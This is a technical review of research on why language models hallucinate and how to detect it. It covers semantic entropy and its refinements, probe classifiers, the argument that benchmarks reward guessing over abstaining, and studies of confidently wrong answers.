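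Longer texts required a less direct method. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers divided these into 150 factual claims, checked each by hand, and found 45 to be false. A resampled sentence might mention the person's family where the original mentioned a profession, so the researchers compared answers to questions instead. A language model wrote six questions for each claim that the claim might have answered, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They then computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions.

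That is 18 new answers for every claim, or 2,700 for the 21 biographies. GPT-4 often declined to answer, and the software could have counted several refusals as agreement. It therefore assigned the maximum uncertainty whenever more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

Discrete semantic entropy detected the false claims better than an adapted form of P(True), and better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only after the software had discarded the most suspicious 20% of the claims. The weakest step was writing the questions, some of which missed the obvious point of the claim.

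### Whether meaning is the right level

Naive entropy and semantic entropy use the same samples and differ mainly in that semantic entropy groups them by meaning. The rise in AUROC from 0.691 to 0.790 with grouping is therefore good evidence that variation in wording obscures the variation that predicts errors. This supports the Linz hypothesis's emphasis on meaning, at least for one-sentence answers.

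Semantic entropy's advantage over naive entropy is smaller for very short answers. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, told six models to answer as briefly as possible. Semantic entropy scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than naive entropy for five of them, and both scored 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B. Brief answers leave less room for rewording, which would explain a smaller gap but not the tie. Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 4.1 words and Llama2-7B's only 2.3, yet grouping by meaning helped with Llama2-7B.

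On summaries and translations, semantic entropy did worse than naive entropy. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a score picks out poor outputs no better than chance and 1 if it ranks them perfectly. For Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, semantic entropy scored 0.36 on summaries and 0.70 on translations, while naive entropy scored 0.43 and 0.73. Two long outputs rarely entail each other in both directions, so nearly every sample gets its own cluster. When all ten samples are in separate clusters, the discrete version of semantic entropy is 2.30 nats whether the text is good or bad.

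*SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2024 tests covered mathematics only through elementary word problems. Two solutions to a harder problem can share almost all their steps and reach different results, or take different routes to the same result, so it is unclear which of these pairs should count as having the same meaning. The paper concludes that a detector would have to consider both the reasoning and the final answer.

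The clustering can fail even on a simple question. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three sampled answers they print, one gives only 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the two-way test puts them in separate clusters. The discrete version gives an entropy of 0.64 nats for these three answers. The method flagged the question as likely to produce an arbitrary error, although the answers were compatible and the difference probably didn't matter.

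### Refinements since 2025

The looser test that Farquhar and colleagues used for the biographies would fix the BSkyB case. It treats two answers as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. But the clusters can then depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "1 November 1998". If the year comes first, both dates match it, and the entropy is 0. If 1 October comes first, 1 November contradicts it and starts a new cluster, and the entropy is 0.64 nats.

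Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, criticise the usual clustering because it is sensitive to order and to mistaken judgments of entailment. They let each answer belong partly to several groups. To measure how close two answers are, they multiply a score for similarity of topic by a score for how far each answer entails the other, both between 0 and 1, and take the square root. KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D would score high on topic (perhaps 0.95) but low on entailment (perhaps 0.02), giving a closeness of about 0.14.

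Nguyen and colleagues also replace clusters with degrees of similarity. For *n* sampled answers, their measure, semantic nearest neighbour entropy (SNNE), is

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

where *f* is the similarity of two answers and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The inner sum is large for an answer that resembles many of the others and small for one that stands alone, so the measure rises as the answers move apart. It can therefore distinguish ten near-paraphrases from ten unrelated answers even when strict clustering puts every answer in its own group. If *f* depends only on whether two answers are in the same cluster, a suitable choice of values turns SNNE back into discrete semantic entropy.

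On short questions, SNNE raised the mean AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.84 for Phi-3-mini, but only from 0.79 to 0.80 for Llama2-7B. Despite its name, the version used for these results measures similarity by shared words in the same order. By this measure, "The target of sotorasib is KRAS G12C" and the same sentence ending in "KRAS G12D" have a similarity of 0.86, because six of the seven words match. Nguyen and colleagues also used word overlap with a reference answer to decide which short answers were correct. Unusual wording could therefore make an answer look both uncertain and wrong, which may have inflated the scores. On summaries, word overlap worked better than entailment or a measure of similar meaning, so the improvement over semantic entropy is not clear evidence that SNNE captures meaning better.

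A different weakness is the small number of samples. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that ten answers usually miss some of the meanings a model could produce, so that discrete semantic entropy comes out too low. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to catch. One of their solutions, the Good-Turing estimate, uses the number of species caught exactly once. If *k* meanings appear among *n* answers and *f₁* of them appear only once, the estimated total is

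kn / (n − f₁)

For the sotorasib counts of 6, 3 and 1, this gives 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3 meanings instead of 3. A similar correction to the entropy, which shrinks the observed shares and gives more weight to rare meanings, raises it from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with a second one based on graded similarity. They tested the combined estimate on five models with up to 12 billion parameters, using the entropy from 100 samples in place of the true value. For Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions, the correction cut the mean squared error from 1.68 to 0.80. It gave the most accurate estimates in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and it also made semantic entropy better at identifying wrong answers.

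However, two estimates of the number of meanings identified wrong answers even better, although they ignore how probable each meaning is. A wide spread of meanings may therefore matter more than the exact shape of the distribution, as the 2023 trivia results had already suggested. SNNE came only sixth in the same ranking, so its lead over semantic entropy seems to depend on how researchers run the comparison.

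None of these refinements can find variation when a model gives the same answer every time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with token probabilities because the two fail on different questions, but reports that hallucinations a model repeats with confidence remain hard to identify. The refinements also haven't replaced the original method. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for comparing detectors, still groups answers by whether they entail each other.

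### Are arbitrary errors the main kind?

Farquhar and colleagues conclude from their tests that arbitrary errors are "a principal category of errors for actual generations". They reason that a trained classifier can learn to recognise any kind of error, while semantic entropy is suited only to arbitrary ones. On their reasoning, if semantic entropy still detects errors better than the classifier, most of the errors must be arbitrary.

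The classifier may simply have been weak. It had 400 training examples for each set of questions, and each input was a list of thousands of numbers from the model's final layer. With so few examples and so many numbers, a classifier can easily learn accidental patterns that don't hold for new questions. This one also used a single pass through the model, whereas semantic entropy used ten answers and GPT-3.5's judgement.

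Later classifiers did much better. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. To obtain training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet, a model with access to web search, check the names, dates and citations in long answers. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their simplest probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for an adapted form of semantic entropy. This probe is mathematically the same type of classifier as the one in the 2024 tests, so the earlier result was not a ceiling for simple classifiers. Long answers are difficult for semantic entropy, but the probes also did better on short trivia questions. (Other researchers have trained probes to predict semantic entropy itself, which avoids the repeated sampling.)

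The most direct test separates the two kinds of error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model had got wrong and sampled 15 more answers to each at a temperature of 0.5. It classed an error as consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. It then measured how well several detectors distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of questions.

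| Detector | Arbitrary errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |

Semantic entropy almost inevitably fails on consistent errors, because these errors by definition do not vary. More surprisingly, a probe trained on the same set of questions outperformed semantic entropy on arbitrary errors in six of the eight cases, and a probe trained on the other set did so in five. A good classifier can therefore outperform semantic entropy whatever the mix of errors, and a poor one can do worse even if many errors are consistent. The comparison with a classifier is thus weak evidence of how common arbitrary errors are.

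There is a better argument for the same conclusion, and it doesn't need the classifier. A question on which all the samples agree has a semantic entropy of 0, the lowest possible score, so a consistent error can at best tie with a correct answer. AUROC counts a tie as half, which limits semantic entropy to 0.5 on consistent errors. (The 0.54 in the table presumably arises because Tan and colleagues used different samples for sorting the errors and for scoring them.) Suppose that semantic entropy scored a perfect 1 on arbitrary errors, and let *a* be their share of all errors. Its overall AUROC would be

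a × 1 + (1 − a) × 0.5

The 0.790 in the 2024 tests requires *a* to be at least 0.58. Most of the wrong answers in those tests therefore came with some variation in meaning, as Farquhar and colleagues supposed. But the software counted even a single stray answer among ten as variation, as well as clustering mistakes like the one over BSkyB.

The choice of questions also favoured arbitrary errors. Some of the question sets come with passages that contain the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld these to make the task harder and "induce confabulations". With the passages, the models made too few errors to study. The share of arbitrary errors may be quite different when a model is given a document. In the 2023 CoQA test, OPT was given a passage, and its ten sampled answers to each question it got wrong had an average of 1.77 distinct meanings. For the average to be that low, all ten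 samples must have had the same meaning for at least 23% of those questions.

The share of errors that are arbitrary may also fall as models grow. Tan and colleagues counted arbitrary and consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, the larger models made far fewer arbitrary errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. If that pattern continues, arbitrary errors may not be the main kind in newer models, even if they were in the models of 2023.

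## The view that training teaches models to guess when uncertain

An uncertain model could reply "I don't know", and the uncertainty hypothesis doesn't explain why it so often names a date or a drug target instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that learning to predict text gives a model a tendency towards plausible falsehoods, and that the tests developers use to judge models then reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

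"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with a test of DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China. The model was asked for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told to answer only if it knew. Despite that instruction, it gave a date in all three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn, and the wrong answers are arbitrary.

### Why prediction leads to falsehoods

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a sentence begins "Mia Holdner's birthday is" and the model has no information about the date. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the penalty is ln 365, or 5.90 nats, whichever date follows. If it puts all its probability on "I don't know", the actual date has a probability of 0 and the penalty is infinite. The penalty therefore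 favours the even spread, and a date drawn at random from that spread is wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem by comparing two tasks, generating valid text and classifying a given text as valid or not. Take a set of plausible texts, of which *V* are valid and *E* are errors. Half of the classification test consists of texts from the source of the training data, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half consists of errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it counts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/*E*. If *q* is the share of the test that it misclassifies, the model's own error rate *e* when it generates text satisfies

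e ≥ 2q − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the cutoff. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cutoff and the total probability of those texts in the source.

The factor of 2 arises because valid texts and errors each make up half of the test, so each erroneous text has a weight of 1/(2*E*). If the classifier mistakes one for valid, the model must give it a probability above the cutoff of 1/*E*, so it adds at least twice as much to *e* as to *q*. Each valid text has half the weight in the test that it has in the source. When many valid texts fall below the cutoff, a calibrated model must put about as much total probability there as the source does. The valid texts can account for at most *V*/*E* of this total, because each has a probability of at most 1/*E*, and the rest goes to errors.

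For one person whose birthday occurs in the source but not in the data the model saw, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Assume that the source always gives the date. The theorem then has these consequences for three imaginary models:

| What the model does | q | δ | Minimum error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 0.50 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
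| Always replies "I don't know" | 0.50 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 0.50 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

A model can avoid the bound only by being miscalibrated, either by abstaining or by being confidently wrong. So the theorem explains arbitrary errors about facts the model never saw, but it gives no reason to expect the model to repeat the same wrong date every time.

Pretraining should keep δ small. If the model's total probability above the cutoff is too high or too low, multiplying those probabilities by some factor and rescaling so that all probabilities sum to one would reduce the training penalty, so the penalty is not yet at a minimum. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this argument. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good outputs.

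Adding "I don't know" to the training data would not solve the problem, because a calibrated model would only copy its frequency. Suppose that in the source of the training data, 70% of replies to a question about this birthday are "I don't know" and the rest give the date. A calibrated model that was never trained on the date would also say "I don't know" 70% of the time and spread the other 30% of its replies across the days of the year, so nearly 30% of its replies would be false.

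### Facts that appear once

Making a forecast from the theorem requires knowing how often a model will encounter facts that were not in its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. For example, if 80 of 100 statements of birthdays concern ten famous people and the other 20 concern people mentioned once each, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 30 people are mentioned only once.

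The model might well have memorised those 20 birthdays, but they indicate how many more such people there are. If 20% of the statements so far were about someone mentioned only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will probably be about someone new. McCabe and colleagues applied this Good-Turing reasoning to unseen meanings.

With a singleton rate of *r* and *N* training examples, and with each fact chosen at random so that nothing else in the data gives it away, the bound is

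e ≥ r − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. If the singleton rate is 20%, there are 364 wrong dates and the model is calibrated, the minimum error rate is 18.0% with 100 million examples. With a million examples it is 7.7%, because the corrections are larger. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, with 100 million examples, an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of no more than about 20.1%, so the bound could not be much higher. These rates assume that people ask about each birthday as often as the source mentions it. Users who ask about obscure people more often than that would get more falsehoods.

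The forecast fits some familiar cases. Country capitals appear many times in large bodies of text, so their singleton rate is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Many birthdays appear only in one obituary, so their singleton rate is higher. But the forecast fits book and article references badly. Publishers and authors advertise their work in many places, so singletons should be rare, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations.

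Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models, meaning models that fail to represent something the data contain. Their clearest example is the trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its prediction is based only on "out of". It can't do better than chance at choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so at least half of its completions are wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered either 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and counted one. No fact was missing from the training data in either case, so this part of the theory covers errors that the uncertainty hypothesis does not.

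### The earlier result on calibrated models

The argument from singletons goes back to Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They considered a model that generates statements without any question to answer, and proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

where *F* is the number of facts, *H* the number of possible falsehoods of the same kind and *n* the number of training documents. Their example of a suitable fact is that a certain person had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all posts about lunch report something that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

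Like the Linz group, Kalai and Vempala work with meanings instead of tokens. They point out that trigram models are calibrated on tokens but mostly produce gibberish, so token calibration is little evidence that a model's text is true. They call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it gives a certain probability have that probability, on average, in natural text.

The proof assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods, the world does not change, the documents are independent samples, each document contains at most one relevant fact, and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The most important assumption is regularity, which means that, given the training data, every statement that does not appear in them is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability. Someone who eats the same lunch every day breaks this rule, because a model could infer tomorrow's lunch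 from today's.

Assuming error-free data and a static world only makes the result stronger, since a model that hallucinates under ideal conditions should do no better under ordinary ones. But the proof depends on the assumption of regularity. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the version of the bound without regular probabilities becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. The 2025 theorem also covers prompted text and allows abstention, but it still assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. Neither theorem covers arithmetic or other matters that follow rules. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, since it could check its output against the text.

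### Why a guess outscores "I don't know"

Post-training could remove these falsehoods by teaching a model to abstain, but this would make the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Most of them give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining.

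A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score of a guess is

p − L(1 − p)

which is above 0 only if *p* exceeds L/(1 + L). The table gives the expected score of guessing at several levels of confidence. Abstaining scores 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
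| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 60% confident, for example, should answer if an error loses it 1 point and abstain if an error loses it 3. Some school and university entrance exams have used such penalties to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues trace the abstention rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

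"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6. The paper argues that separate hallucination tests won't help much as long as the main benchmark scores reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive either, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" whenever the search finds nothing useful.

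The least documented step is how a test score changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed explanation is that developers use scores to choose among data, designs and training methods, and so favour those that lead models to guess. The incentive is more direct when reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, because the training then applies the rule in the table's "no penalty" column. But Kalai and colleagues describe no experiment comparing models developed under different scoring rules, so their account of why hallucination persists is plausible but unproven.

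### Two models from 2025

OpenAI illustrated the trade-off with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of their argument. They then added an instruction telling the model to make its best guess, because only fully correct answers would earn credit. Newer models have since replaced both o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

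| Model and condition | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI's 2025 figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, OpenAI's 2025 figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, repeat | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, repeat | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On OpenAI's figures, a penalty of 0.05 points per error would have put the newer model ahead. GPT-5-mini's two rows are a better comparison because the model and the questions are the same. The instruction to guess nearly quadrupled its wrong answers. It answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its correct answers rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, roughly 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when free to abstain. So GPT-5-mini had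 mostly abstained on questions it was likely to get wrong, and the instruction led it to answer them incorrectly.

The same figures show a limit, because GPT-5-mini was wrong in more than half of the answers it gave, even though it was free to abstain and nobody had told it to guess.

GPT-5-mini is also a problem for the argument about incentives. OpenAI released the model even though it abstained on half of the questions and most leaderboards gave no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues could reply that abstaining lowered the newer model's accuracy score, which is their point, but developers can evidently train models to abstain despite the pressure from leaderboards.

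### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests include the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors cost nothing and hold back when they are expensive, and no single threshold has to suit every use. In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They also tested a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. These are the results without a stated rule, calculated from their rounded scores:

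| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with remedy | Wrong with remedy | No answer with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The remedy cut wrong answers by a third to two thirds, but it also reduced accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

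When the rule was stated, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. With a penalty of 1 point per error, Gemini 3 Pro's average rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty, a modified remedy that chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining improved scores by one or two hundredths of a point. Stating the penalty also helped by itself. Without the remedy, Grok 4 averaged 0.22 when the 1-point penalty was stated, and would have averaged 0.02 if it hadn't been.

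This experiment shows that a different test would favour a different choice by developers, but not that they would make that choice or that a model trained under the new rule would hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users do not normally state a penalty when they ask a question. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates products that answer from retrieved documents. It deducts 4 points for an error, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. Similarly, it does not tell the products about this rule, because it aims to measure how they behave as shipped.

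### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala deny that their result proves hallucination can't be stopped, though headlines have often presented such results that way. The 2025 paper gives the counterexample of a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it would predict text poorly.

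Xu and colleagues (2024) argue separately, from the theory of computation, that hallucination is inevitable. They proved that, for some ways of defining the right answers, every computable language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design and training data. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof but deny that it matters in practice, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, if users send input number *k* with probability 1/2ᵏ, a model that fails on every input after the twentieth fails on infinitely many inputs but on only about one request in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of hallucination can be brought as close to zero as one likes, given suitable algorithms, enough good training data and some knowledge of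 how long the inputs tend to be.

This answers the argument from computability, but not the singleton bound. Suzuki and colleagues set aside Kalai and Vempala's result on the grounds that it concerns training data that differ from the real world. That description is loose, since Kalai and Vempala draw both from the same source, and the problem is that a finite sample misses part of it. The two results are compatible, because with enough data every birthday would appear many times, the singleton rate would fall to zero and the bound would vanish. Real training sets may not approach this point, since Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears only once however large the collection grows. The singleton bound is therefore the one with practical consequences, at least for models that do not abstain or look things up.

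The argument rests on idealised assumptions, so it needs testing. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) as largely confirming the relation between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

### Uncertainty as the occasion for a guess

This view and the Linz hypothesis agree about where many errors occur. Both predict errors when a model has a wide distribution over meanings, as when it can't tell the true date from 364 false ones. They differ over what produces the false statement. Kalai and colleagues hold that uncertainty creates the opportunity for error, but that the model asserts something false because its training favoured answering over abstaining. GPT-5-mini's results support this explanation, since an instruction that neither added nor removed facts changed how often the model produced falsehoods. Further evidence comes from experiments that let models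 say "I don't know" and from research on the internal circuits behind refusals.

A defender of the hypothesis could accept all this and still call uncertainty a cause, because the instruction to guess would have done no harm if GPT-5-mini had been certain of the right answers. This kind of error seems to require both uncertainty and encouragement to guess. Which one to call the cause depends partly on which one developers can change. They can reward abstention even though they can't put every birthday in the training data.

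That remedy works only if a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although under the stated rule answering was worthwhile only above that level. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the general point that a model with badly calibrated confidence isn't really abstaining below a given threshold, however often it abstains.

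*CalibraRL* (2026) reports the same weakness in a model that answers from retrieved documents. The model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 32 percentage points, and many of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. With a penalty of 3, the best policy for a model that acts on confidence that high is to answer. *CalibraRL* proposes a training reward that penalises the gap between confidence and correctness, because a reward for correctness alone treats low-confidence and high-confidence errors the same.

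## The view that models often hallucinate with certainty

Confident hallucinations, meaning those with high model probability or low semantic entropy, are a problem for abstention and direct evidence against the idea that all hallucination comes from uncertainty.

A defender of the hypothesis could discount many of these cases. If the training data repeated a falsehood, a model can be certain of it for the same reason it is certain of a truth, and the Linz group's definition of hallucination seems to exclude such errors. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, therefore looked for cases where a model hallucinated with certainty about facts it had evidently learned. These cases are harder to dismiss as evidence against the general hypothesis, because neither uncertainty nor ignorance seems to explain them.

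### Three checks

Simhi and colleagues first check whether the model knows the answer. They give it three worked examples and then the plain question, taken from TriviaQA or from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The model answers six times, once by greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They count the answer as known only if all six attempts match the dataset's answer exactly.

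Next, the model answers the same question after an unrelated preamble. In the "Child" setting, the writer wants help with the tricky parts of a big school project. In the "Alice-Bob" setting, two students are taking a hard test that they only need to pass. Alice, the smarter one, asks the questions, and Bob "will try his best". This preamble also contains deliberate spelling mistakes. If the greedy answer no longer contains the correct answer, it is a candidate hallucination. Removing synonyms, near-matches and other doubtful cases then eliminated between 10% and 45% of the candidates.

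The last check is whether the model was certain of the wrong answer. Simhi and colleagues measured this in three ways:

- The probability of the answer's first token, ignoring filler such as "The answer is".
- The gap between that probability and the probability of the next most likely token.
- Semantic entropy over ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1, using the 2023 formula that gives every meaning cluster equal weight.

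If a model gives "Pacific" a probability of 0.7 and "Indian" 0.2, for example, the first measure is 0.7 and the second is 0.5.

Each measure needs a threshold above which an answer counts as certain. Simhi and colleagues chose the value *t* that minimises

(wrong answers with certainty above *t*) + (right answers with certainty below *t*)

Suppose five wrong answers have certainties of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and five right answers have 0.35, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.65 misclassifies only two of the ten, the wrong answer at 0.9 and the right one at 0.35, and no other threshold does better. One of the five wrong answers therefore counts as certain. The researchers also used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the full data, right answers are far more common, which would lower the threshold and make more hallucinations count as certain.

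### How often models were certain and wrong

Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were above the threshold. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all open models from 2024, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. In one case, the instruction-tuned Llama was asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. It correctly answered hydrogen chloride when asked the plain question. After the Child preamble, it answered hydrogen gas, with a first-token probability of 0.98 and a semantic entropy of practically zero.

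These percentages are shares of a small group of errors. With the Child preamble, Mistral-7B gave 691 hallucinations and 18,916 right answers on the TriviaQA questions it knew. About 20% of the hallucinations, or roughly 140 answers, had a first-token probability above the threshold of 0.5. They make up about 0.7% of the answers to these questions.

Instruction-tuned models were more certain of their hallucinations than base models were. About 20% of the instruction-tuned Mistral's hallucinations had a probability of at least 0.9, while about 20% of the base model's had a probability of at least 0.5. This fits the loss of calibration that OpenAI found in GPT-4 after reinforcement learning. The larger Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its hallucinations as Gemma-2-9B, and sometimes slightly more certain.

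Any noisy measure of certainty will put a few hallucinations above a threshold by chance, so Simhi and colleagues tested whether the same questions produced high-certainty hallucinations with both preambles. They divided the number of questions that did so with both by the number that did so with at least one. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by first-token probability, this overlap was 27.4%, compared with 3.6% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size. If each preamble had produced 100 high-certainty hallucinations, they would share about 43 questions at 27.4% overlap and about 7 at 3.6%.

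However, comparing with random sets exaggerates the contrast. In an appendix, the overlap for the least certain hallucinations is 17.9% for Llama on TriviaQA. Much of the recurrence therefore seems to arise because a model tends to answer a given question with similar certainty under both preambles. Certain hallucinations still overlapped more than the least certain ones in every model and question set, and the gap was widest in the instruction-tuned versions (36.5% against 14.4% for Mistral on TriviaQA).

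### Whether the preambles create the errors

A weakness of the Alice-Bob preamble is that it describes Bob as the less able student, so a wrong answer might be a good prediction of what he would write. The model could be playing the role of Bob, in which case its certainty would be about Bob's answer rather than the fact. The Child preamble doesn't suggest a wrong answer, but it could still distract the model.

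A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, October 2025), partly answers this. It acknowledges that the Alice-Bob preamble puts "subtle pressure" on the model to answer incorrectly, and compares it with three other kinds of preamble. "Truthful" preambles ask for accuracy, as in "Offer information that is fully correct and factual." "Persona" preambles imitate characters such as a nervous speaker or an old granny. "Realistic" preambles are mostly plain requests for help or instructions to answer accurately, but they also include the Child and Alice-Bob texts. The table gives the percentage of known answers on Natural Questions that became wrong.

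| Preamble | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 7.1 | 10.6 | 9.2 |
| Truthful | 8.2 | 11.9 | 9.7 |
| Persona | 9.0 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Alice-Bob | 9.0 | 13.9 | 12.3 |

If role-play were the main cause, the rates in the Alice-Bob row should be much higher than those in the Truthful row, but they differ by at most 2.7 points. On TriviaQA, all the rates were between 3.7% and 6.4%. One truthful preamble led Mistral to change its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Four annotators rated the wording of five of the realistic preambles from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). The mean was 2.56, compared with 3.60 for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

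Some answers may also have changed because the model saw three worked examples before the plain question but only one after the preamble. Simhi and colleagues found that their test of knowledge was fairly stable when they varied its settings, but removing all the examples changed the classification of about 20% of questions.

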